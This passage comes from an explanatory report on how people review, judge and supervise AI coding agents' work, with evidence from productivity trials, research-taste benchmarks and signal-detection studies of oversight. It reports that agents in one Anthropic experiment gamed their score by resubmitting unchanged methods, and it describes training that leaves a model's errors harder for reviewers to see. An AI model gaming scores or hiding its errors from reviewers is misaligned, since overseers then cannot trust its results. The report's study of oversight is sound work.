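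The study can't show that agents' code needs more discussion, because the researchers had no comparison group and did not measure which code agents had written. They attribute the growth to people because automated accounts opened fewer than 0.2% of the pull requests, but a developer can submit an agent's code from a personal account. They counted general discussion but left out comments on particular lines of code. Their estimate of how many recent comments came from bots is based on ten pull requests.

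The projects also became far more popular. Monthly contributors to vLLM rose from 12 to 274, while merged pull requests per contributor fell slightly, from about 3.2 a month to 2.9. The load on the people running the project still grew. Merged pull requests rose from 38 a month to 797, which, at the average number of comments per pull request in each period, means roughly 2,900 comments a month instead of 33.

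*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, because it covers agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects. The table converts the paper's percentages into shares of all pull requests.

| Who reviewed it | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |
| Agents only | 41% | 35% |
| Agents and people | 24% | 14% |
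| People only | 6% | 17% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of other people's, but about 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on people's.

Agarwal and colleagues found much more human review in their sample from GitHub. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same rate as for people's pull requests. The two studies differ widely even on code that people wrote, so the difference probably comes from the choice of projects and the rules for counting. For example, Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends solely on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer.

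When reviewers comment on agents' code, they most often question whether it works correctly, followed by its structure, documentation and style. Farrag and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) both cite this ranking from a study of 19,450 comments on particular lines. The latter also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. Comments are an incomplete record of what people changed, because a developer may fix a fault without commenting. Of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), only 22% had any review comments.

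More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests code changes. According to O'Reilly, CircleCI's figures show a 59% increase in these runs, but a 7% drop in the number that the median team got through on its main branch, the shared version it releases from. Slow reviewers could account for some of that drop, but so could failed builds, since the share of builds that succeeded fell to a five-year low of 70.8%.

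### Does reading use up the time saved?

METR's productivity trials timed whole tasks, including specifying, waiting and reading as well as writing. In the first, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in early 2025, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points. The slowdown is now a historical result, since the models were far weaker than today's, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust developers' estimates of how much time AI saves them.

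METR's follow-up began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Some also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count.

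Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI saves time on new code but less, or none, on mature codebases. That would fit Goedecke's account, since a new project has no existing system for the agent to understand. The follow-up doesn't support the conjecture, because the new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including newer and less mature ones, but showed the smaller gain. However, the intervals overlap too much for this to be strong evidence against it.

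In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers early in 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

Newer models do seem to save time compared with older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, and everyone, like the accountant, had a number to check their work against, in this case the script's running time.

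### Comprehension debt

Leaving code unread causes problems later, even if every change works. Comprehension debt is the gap between what a codebase contains and what the people responsible for it understand. It differs from technical debt, the older term for shortcuts in the code itself, because it can grow even when the code is excellent. It also existed before AI, for example when someone inherited a departed colleague's program. Agents can make it grow faster because they add code that no person has understood.

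Not reading the code becomes a problem when somebody has to change or explain the system. Suppose the shop's developer had merged the new function without reading it, and customers complained in December that the page showed no refund. The developer would look at `refunds.amount`, find the 60-day rule correctly in place and not see what was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that shallow reviews leave developers with a poorer understanding of the codebase, which makes their next reviews shallower.

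An agent can help reduce comprehension debt by explaining the code. In Huang and colleagues' survey, ten respondents found agents suitable for explaining code and errors and one did not, but respondents were evenly split on whether agents help people understand a project's architecture. An agent could probably find the shop's second refund rule within minutes of the first complaint. It may have more trouble explaining why the period is 30 days if the reason was given only in a conversation that nobody wrote down. No study described here measures how large comprehension debt becomes or how much harm it does, and better agents may reduce that harm.

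Reading every line helps keep comprehension debt down, but it becomes impractical when agents write thousands of lines an hour. Many developers in Agarwal and colleagues' sources prefer to require human approval only for risky changes, such as those affecting payments or passwords, and rely on automated checks for the rest. The researchers warn that if reviewers look only at the overall design, the debt can grow even when they concentrate hard.

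This approach requires less reading, but someone who can read code still has to decide which changes are risky, and the list of changed files can mislead them. The shop's refund change touched only a page that displays information, so a rule based on file names would probably have let it through. A developer who glanced at the last line would have seen that the page was calculating money, and would have had a reason to read the other four lines.

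## Judgement about goals and between alternatives

The shop's developer can learn from the code that the cancellation page and the payment system apply different refund rules, but not whether the shop should give refunds for 30 days or 60. That choice depends on how a longer period would probably affect sales and returns, and on how much the owner cares about each.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb built their account of AI on the distinction between prediction and judgement, notably in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They define prediction as estimating what is likely to happen, and judgement as working out how much each outcome is worth to whoever is deciding. A decision requires both, so cheap and accurate predictions don't remove the need for judgement.

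Suppose two shop owners are considering a 60-day refund period. For each shop, a model predicts an 80% chance of €10,000 in extra profit and a 20% chance that increased returns will cost €20,000. One owner has savings, but the other needs the cash for January's rent and would give up a further €40,000 to avoid losing her premises. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them in thousands of euros, with keeping the current 30-day period counted as zero.

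| Owner | Profit rises (80%) | Returns flood in (20%) | Expected worth of 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has savings | +10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4 |
| Needs the cash for rent | +10 | −60 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 |

The owner with savings should extend the period and the other should not, although they agree about what will happen. The second owner would gain from extending if the risk of a flood were below one in seven, so a small trial that lowered the estimate to 10% would be enough to change her decision. The threshold for the owner with savings is one in three. These thresholds depend on the owners' values, so a better forecast would not change them.

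### Authority, preferences and foresight

Besides putting values on outcomes, "good judgement" in everyday speech can mean having the authority to set a goal, knowing what the affected people want, or foreseeing which option will turn out well. Better models affect these three very differently.

Authority comes from a role. The owner may set the refund period because the shop is hers, even if an agent would choose a better one. She can give this authority away openly, by letting an agent approve refunds under €50, or gradually, by accepting every recommendation without thinking about it. Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions in its coding sessions, but this finding is not evidence that they decided better than Claude would have. Authority guarantees that some person stays involved, but not that the person is skilled or well paid, or that the work needs many such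 people.

What people want is a matter of fact, and a model may learn much of it. When Anthropic described its Opus 4.7 model as more "tasteful", a spokesperson told Axios that this meant its work was closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great (*AI's taste test*, 2026). Developers can train a model towards that standard using examples and ratings, although Axios reports that some AI optimists and some critics argue that taste cannot be taught to a machine. For more personal preferences, Alexandre's *Agentic Taste Modeling* describes a benchmark of how well agents predict what a particular person would endorse, given that person's Twitter archive.

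Similarly, an agent with access to the second owner's accounts and messages might work out how much she fears for her premises. It could then predict her judgement too. This is harder when she faces a new kind of choice, because she may not know what she wants until she has thought about it. Models also still misread simpler wishes. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted.

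Foresight is the only one of these abilities that people can score against later events. If a model gives each of a hundred outcomes an 80% chance, about 80 of them should happen, and anyone who kept the forecasts can count how many did. But no later event could show that the second owner was wrong to value her premises as highly as she did.

### Choosing between research proposals

Most attempts to measure judgement have dealt with research, where a poor choice of project can waste months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements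 in pairs and revised their scores.

The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model gets a pair right by choosing the proposal that researcher scored higher. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from the two researchers who had discussed the same question separately. Their scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

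On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. Fable 5's score was at the edge of that range, and with 19 models in the test, one could have got there by luck. But its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more before answering, which is some evidence of real ability. Newer models haven't clearly improved on this. Baig and colleagues found Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two even newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

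One systematic mistake may explain part of the poor performance. The instructions told both researchers and models not to concentrate on how well a proposal answered the question behind it, but models often did so when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. Models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs when Baig and colleagues hid the question. This is more a failure to apply the researchers' criteria than a lack of foresight, and developers may be able to correct it.

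Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals on their own. That is six minutes per proposal, much less than most people would want before committing to months of work.

### When agents can try things and measure the results

In the same month, an experiment at Anthropic seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Public benchmarks already measured all ten. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score,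 and used it and the other agents' results to choose its next method.

For comparison, 28 researchers who had each published on at least one of these problems proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten, with up to eight hours to spend on each idea. On all seven problems, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The agents' methods also improved the models' scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

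Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20%. But this compares the agents' best methods with the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The researchers also had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. On three of the seven problems, none of their ideas both improved the model's behaviour and left its general abilities intact. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck. Agents even resubmitted unchanged methods in the hope of a higher score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating. For these reasons, Chen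 and colleagues don't treat the experiment as a direct contest between people and agents.

Making many attempts and measuring the results can make up for poor judgement. Suppose a researcher's favourite idea has a 20% chance of working and each of an agent's ideas has a 2% chance. With one attempt each, the researcher is ten times as likely to succeed. But if the agent can make 150 independent attempts and recognise a success, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The agents' real attempts were not independent. On excessive agreement with users, for example, 98% of their methods relied on the same published technique, which made extra attempts less useful. However, the agents also learned from earlier scores, which improved later attempts. The TASTE benchmark allows one choice and no experiments, so a model can do badly on it and still succeed when it can test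 many ideas.

The search works only if each attempt takes few resources and the score measures something that matters. A training run takes only half an hour, but a company can't open 150 branches to find the best town. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that tasks with a score anyone can check suit agents, but people still have to decide which scores are worth raising and why. In the experiment at Anthropic, people chose the ten problems and the benchmarks.

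Within those limits, the agents did not need an expert to suggest a promising direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in another 30. Both groups performed about equally well.

A later experiment, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), also let people learn from results. It separated choosing experiments from programming them. Models and 24 human experts described the experiments they wanted to the same coding agent, read its reports and decided what to try next. Each had 40 hours of computing time per problem, and the researchers compared models with the best human attempt at each of eight problems. To reach the same scores, the best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much.

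This is stronger evidence that models can match experts at deciding what to try. But each problem had only three experts on average, and they could not use AI to design experiments, though many would at work. Jaffe and Sherburn also fixed the problems in advance and chose ones that gave quick feedback. They count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but their benchmark doesn't measure it.

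### Choosing the question

Choosing a question and answering it are separate achievements. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude's help in November 2026, according to Understanding AI's article that month, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tried to measure both in political science. They showed 19 models summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, and asked them to propose studies of American politics. PhD candidates and AI models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which.

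The graders preferred the study designs of nearly every model released since January 2026. GPT-4, one of the oldest models in the test, won only 9% of its comparisons on design. Newer models looked for natural experiments (events that happen to affect some people or places and not others), while older ones tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't. But the graders often found the newer models' questions much less valuable than Snyder's.

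It is unclear how much this result shows about the models, because the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were good. The graders didn't know who had written each question, so their grades can't be explained by a preference for questions asked by people. Hall and Myers wonder whether people have such a preference, which could matter in academic life. The graders may have preferred Snyder's questions on average while disagreeing about individual ones. A developer could train a model to match that average, but it would be an imprecise target.

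*IdeaTaste* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a much larger scale. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from literature ending in 2025, which the researchers compared with work published in the same fields in 2026. The models chose many of the same tasks and methods as people did, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated those proposals furthest behind the human work on expected success. Proposals with no human counterpart did worst, which suggests that most of them were weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed. These ratings are still forecasts, though, and researchers can overlook good ideas for years.

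### Is judgement a lasting human advantage?

Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, argues that as execution gets cheaper, recognising good work and deciding which problems are worth solving become more valuable. Developers train agents largely by rewarding success on problems with clear objectives, which Paxton thinks most real problems lack. This plausibly explains why agents improved at programming before they improved at choosing what to program. But people may not choose well, because a lack of clear feedback makes it harder for them to learn too.

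Experts' disagreements suggest that this is a real problem. Before any discussion, the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. An employer relying on one of them for judgement would therefore often get different advice than another would give. The 77% figure applies to pairs selected for strong confidence and a wide gap in scores after discussion.

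In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements came from somebody misreading the proposal. Another 23% came from different predictions, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Results could eventually settle those. In 21%, the researchers gave different weights to a project's importance, novelty and chances of success, or combined them differently. These disagreements can persist after everybody knows how the project turned out.

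It also takes a long time to tell from results who has good foresight. Someone who picks the better of two options 60% of the time needs about 96 decisions before that record can be distinguished from chance by the usual statistical standard. A manager who makes four major choices a year would need 24 years. Even that assumes somebody finds out how the rejected options would have turned out, which rarely happens.

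Faster measures of a project's worth can mislead. *TastyBench*, an earlier benchmark, scored models on predicting how quickly a paper would gather citations. The models did badly, but the researchers suspected that citation speed was a flawed measure. A fashionable paper can collect citations quickly without leading to useful later work.

The human advantage is therefore least secure where results arrive quickly. On the problems in Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Models trained on quick experiments may also learn to predict the results of slower ones. Chen and colleagues propose training models to predict whether a method will work before anyone tests it, so that researchers can run expensive experiments only on the most promising ideas.

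Where results take years to appear, people may keep the work longer, partly because nobody can show that a model would do it better. This protects people with poor judgement as well as those with good judgement. Some of what people contribute will also be knowledge with little value elsewhere. A shop owner who needs the rent money can best say what losing her premises would mean, but no other shop would pay her for that knowledge.

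## Noticing the agent's errors

An agent can work on the right task and still return a faulty result. The accountant noticed the hidden card fees because two balances disagreed. Many results come without such a warning, and whoever checks them has to decide from the work itself whether to object. Signal detection theory describes such decisions using two separate factors: how well people can tell faulty cases from sound ones, and how readily they object. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems.

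### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose agents now send the online shop's team 200 changes a week, of which 5% are faulty. One developer reviews them all. She objects to 60% of the faulty changes (her hit rate) and 10% of the sound ones (her false alarm rate).

| | She objects | She approves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 faulty changes | 6 hits | 4 misses |
| 190 sound changes | 19 false alarms | 171 correct approvals |

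Of her 25 objections, 19 are mistaken, even though her false alarm rate is only 10%, because there are 19 sound changes for every faulty one. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes the same four outcomes for each bag an airport screener checks, where a false alarm means a second search of a harmless bag.

The theory assumes that every change arouses some suspicion, and that faulty changes arouse more on average. The levels of suspicion overlap, because some correct changes look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer objects whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by faulty changes and by correct ones, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of change, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),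 where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For this reviewer, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5.

She can move her threshold without becoming any better at telling the groups apart. The table shows what would happen if her sensitivity stayed the same.

| Threshold for objecting | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Faults caught, of 10 | Mistaken objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
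| Low | 84% | 30% | 8 | 57 of 65 |
| Middle | 60% | 10% | 6 | 19 of 25 |
| High | 30% | 2% | 3 | 4 of 7 |

If she were more suspicious, she would catch two more faults but raise 38 more false alarms. Greater skill means greater sensitivity, which d′ measures. With a d′ of 2.5, she could catch 89% of the faults and still raise only 19 false alarms.

The rates in this example are not unusually bad. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI assessments of teaching videos and had experts review the assessments. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, which implies a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 51% of the errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those in which it overlooked something.

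### Why supervision gets harder as agents improve

Suppose a better agent cuts the share of faulty changes from 5% to 1%. If the reviewer's hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, about 20 of her 21 objections each week would be mistaken. Few people would keep objecting when they were wrong that often, so she would probably raise her threshold for objecting and miss more of the remaining faults.

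People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it by asking people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in the clinic. Seven of the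 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session. False alarms were less common in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, but the difference was not significant.

The two settings differed in how common cancer was, and the radiologists also knew that the session was a study. But they had more reason to try hard in the clinic, where they believed every patient was real.

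A higher threshold seems to be the main cause of the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably.

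Thresholds rose further in experiments that told people after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Code reviewers often learn quickly that an objection was mistaken, but a fault they missed may take months to appear, and no one may ever trace it. This uneven feedback probably raises their thresholds too, although the experiments used images, not code.

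Attention also fades. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered during a search and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). This explanation can be reconciled with a higher threshold for objecting, because someone who stops paying attention and approves everything has fewer hits and fewer false alarms, just like someone who has become reluctant to object. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites research suggesting that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours, and adds that operators of very reliable machines tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

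Pay may help keep supervisors vigilant, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay required rises as the AI becomes more accurate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that people's tendency to miss rare targets has otherwise been hard to reduce. Inserting short bursts in which targets are common and people get feedback has worked in the laboratory. A software team could similarly plant known faults among its agents' changes. The team could also use the share of planted faults it caught to estimate its hit rate, which it can't otherwise do because it doesn't know how many faults everyone missed.

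Better agents can still reduce the number of faults that the reviewer misses, even if she catches a smaller share of them. If her hit rate fell to 30% while only 1% of changes were faulty, she would miss 1.4 faults a week instead of four. But if the team accepted so much more work that she had to review about 570 changes a week, she would again miss four.

### Work that looks finished

A person reviewing an agent's work also usually sees the agent's answer before working out her own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not report it, or to follow wrong advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found both errors among experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent the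 bias. The review also covers complacency, which means monitoring a system too little and arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Many of the developers Park and colleagues observed turned to something else while an agent ran.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions. The experiment measured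 how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, and a real system might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

Fluent language may make automation bias worse, though the same review found no studies that tested this directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how training could make a model's errors harder to notice. If people reward answers that look correct, training will discourage the errors they notice but not the ones they miss, so the remaining errors will be disproportionately hard to see. These errors may also look unlike human errors, so a reviewer who knows where junior colleagues usually make mistakes could look in the wrong places.

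Two experiments have tested whether people notice errors in agents' work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without any outward sign. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

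Showing people more of an agent's process does not necessarily help them catch its errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they run. But participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small errors with large consequences even when they could see a detailed list of the agent's steps. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

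### Twenty professionals and a missing column

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave the same agent and flawed data to five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers at a large technology company. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanations. The dataset described how employees worked but did not record who had left. Participants were told this in the instructions and asked to deal with it.

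Somebody therefore had to invent a label, the column of outcomes that a model learns to predict. In the researchers' trials, an agent given only the instructions invented the label from the same columns it later used to predict it, which is a form of label leakage. For example, an agent might decide that everyone who works more than ten hours a week outside office hours has "left", and then train a model with those hours as an input.

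| Employee | Hours outside office time | Invented label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| Ben | 12 | Left | Left | Left |
| Chloe | 3 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| David | 2 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

The model has only relearned the ten-hour rule, so it matches the invented label every time and the notebook shows 100% accuracy. It matches what really happened only half the time, which is no better than chance. Using January's hours to predict a label built from March's would remove the circularity, but the model would still be predicting long hours, not departures.

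Fifteen of the 20 participants trained a model, and 11 of their notebooks contained label leakage. None of those 11 people noticed it. Only two participants, both experienced data scientists, recognised the leakage or deliberately avoided it. Two novices also produced notebooks without leakage, but neither showed any sign of knowing about the problem.

The researchers classed eight people as experts and 12 as novices, based on their self-rated experience and confidence in data science. Among those who trained a model, leakage affected four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices. One more expert with leakage would have put the experts' rate above the novices'.

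After the task, participants answered questions about which model they had built, what its label and inputs were, whether the data had lacked a real label, and whether the model had leakage. Experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. Three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the work to three more agents and two loops, and ran out of time before reviewing their output.

People who understood more completed less of the notebook. Two designers completed every part and scored zero on understanding, while one data scientist scored 100% on understanding but completed an eighth of the notebook. The table shows the main comparisons. Completeness covers the four things the task asked for, and validity covers whether the analysis was sound.

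| Comparison | Result | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, experts and novices | 51% and 22% | No (p about 0.12, calculated from the averages and spreads) |
| Validity, experts and novices | 59% and 50% | No |
| Completeness, people with high and low understanding | 30% and 76% | Yes (p = 0.015) |
| Validity, people with high and low understanding | 62% and 51% | No |
| Closer involvement in the work and understanding | Correlation of 0.73 | Yes (p = 0.001) |
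| Closer involvement in the work and completeness | Correlation of −0.59 | Yes (p = 0.006) |
| Trust in AI and confidence in the result | Correlation of 0.68 | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Trust in AI and completeness or validity | No clear relationship | No |

Trust in the agent, measured before the task, predicted how good people thought their work was, but not its actual quality. An employer who asks staff whether they are happy with an agent's output may therefore learn mostly how much they trusted the agent to begin with.

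Twenty people from one company are too few to settle any of this. The researchers ran many comparisons, some of which could be significant by chance, and they describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The trade-off between understanding and finishing may also be largely due to the 30-minute limit, since the original hiring test allowed several days. The most secure result is that most of these professionals, including most of the experts who trained a model, handed in a model with a basic flaw and did not know it.

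Two participants had agents criticise the work or compare it with the list of requirements. Both produced complete notebooks, but neither caught the leakage. The comparison could not have exposed it, because leakage breaks none of the listed requirements. Another participant read the agent's output closely but said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Novices also tended to stay less involved than they had said they usually would, though they had been describing their normal jobs, not an unfamiliar task.

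The participants then reviewed, without AI, a plan and a notebook from a different analysis, in which the researchers had planted eight defects. Fourteen people noticed that the analysis excluded everyone who had never used the product, although it was supposed to measure how many people had adopted it. This exclusion was stated openly in the text. Nobody noticed that the code skipped a cleaning step described in the text, or pointed out that the results showed almost no relationship between using the product and working with colleagues, a finding missing from the written interpretation. To catch either defect, a reader had to compare a statement with the code or numbers behind it.

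### When a test has already failed

Beginners can do well once they know that something is wrong. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a small program in words, and the model GPT-4o-mini wrote the code. Whenever the code passed a set of hidden tests, the system had the model insert a bug, such as counting every item twice. The system then checked that the new version ran but failed a test, and gave it to the student.

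Students whose first code contained an inserted bug began by editing it 68% of the time, and 92% of those who did fixed the program without going back to the model. When the first code contained one of the model's own mistakes, 45% began by editing it, and 63% of those succeeded. The typical repair changed four characters for an inserted bug and 24 for one of the model's own mistakes.

This comparison doesn't show that inserted bugs are inherently easier. The system inserted them only after the model had produced a correct program, so those students had already described the task well and had one small fault left to repair. The course had also warned students to expect mistakes, and the system showed them the failed test. The experiment therefore measured how well they could find and repair a fault they knew existed, whereas Ma and colleagues' participants first had to suspect one. Most beginners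 succeeded with the warning and most professionals failed without it, which suggests that it helped, but the tasks and people differ too much to calculate by how much.

### What it takes to notice

To notice an error, a person needs some expectation of the right answer that doesn't come from the agent. The accountant's expectation came from the closing balances. A data scientist who knows how hard it is to predict resignations will find 95% accuracy suspicious, while a designer may find it reassuring. Expectations about professional conventions come from domain understanding.

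Tests written by the agent are a poor substitute for an independent check. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence, and that somebody has to check whether they capture what the user wanted. The shop's refund function passed its test because the code and the test both ignored earlier refunds. Someone who writes down a rough answer before opening the agent's result at least has a figure the agent could not have influenced.

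Knowing how agents typically fail helps a person choose a check that could expose the fault. Suppose 5% of results are faulty, and every sound result passes a certain check. If 90% of faulty results also pass, a result that passes still has a 4.5% chance of being faulty, almost the same as before the check. If only 20% of faulty results pass, the chance drops to about 1%. Rerunning the attrition notebook is a weak check of the first kind, because a model with leakage still runs without errors. A better check is to list the columns used to create the label and the model's input columns, and look for overlap. This takes a few minutes, but only someone who knows about leakage would think of it. People often learn about such failures by doing the work themselves, and they do less of that work once agents take it over.

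More checking prevents some misses but not others. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and suggests that little besides more time and attention will reduce such errors. If a reviewer misses 40% of faults at random, adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate would leave only 16% undetected, although the two would also raise more false alarms. But if neither reviewer knows what leakage is, both will miss it however long they look. All 20 of Ma and colleagues' participants overlooked the same two defects, so a twenty-first would probably not have helped much.

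Models have an advantage in checking notebooks because they can compare every statement with the code behind it without getting distracted. But they can still miss errors they have been told to look for. Ma and colleagues gave a recent OpenAI model a written description of leakage and used it to help grade the notebooks. Human graders still had to correct 15 of its 160 scores, mostly because it had missed leakage or otherwise misjudged the leakage item. The model did much better than the participants, who had no such description while they worked.

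## When a human check is worth its cost

More checking catches more errors, but it takes time, and the person checking is often not the one harmed by the errors. If the accountant approves a wrong reconciliation without checking it, she saves an hour, but the company's books are wrong. A check can therefore be worth the time to an employer but not to the worker who does it. Some checks aren't worth the time to anyone, because people also object to sound work and replace it with something worse.

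### A model of delegating and checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the conflict between worker and employer mathematically. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an agent and accept the result, or delegate it and check the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task from scratch. The worker chooses the option that is best for them, while the employer judges only the outcome.

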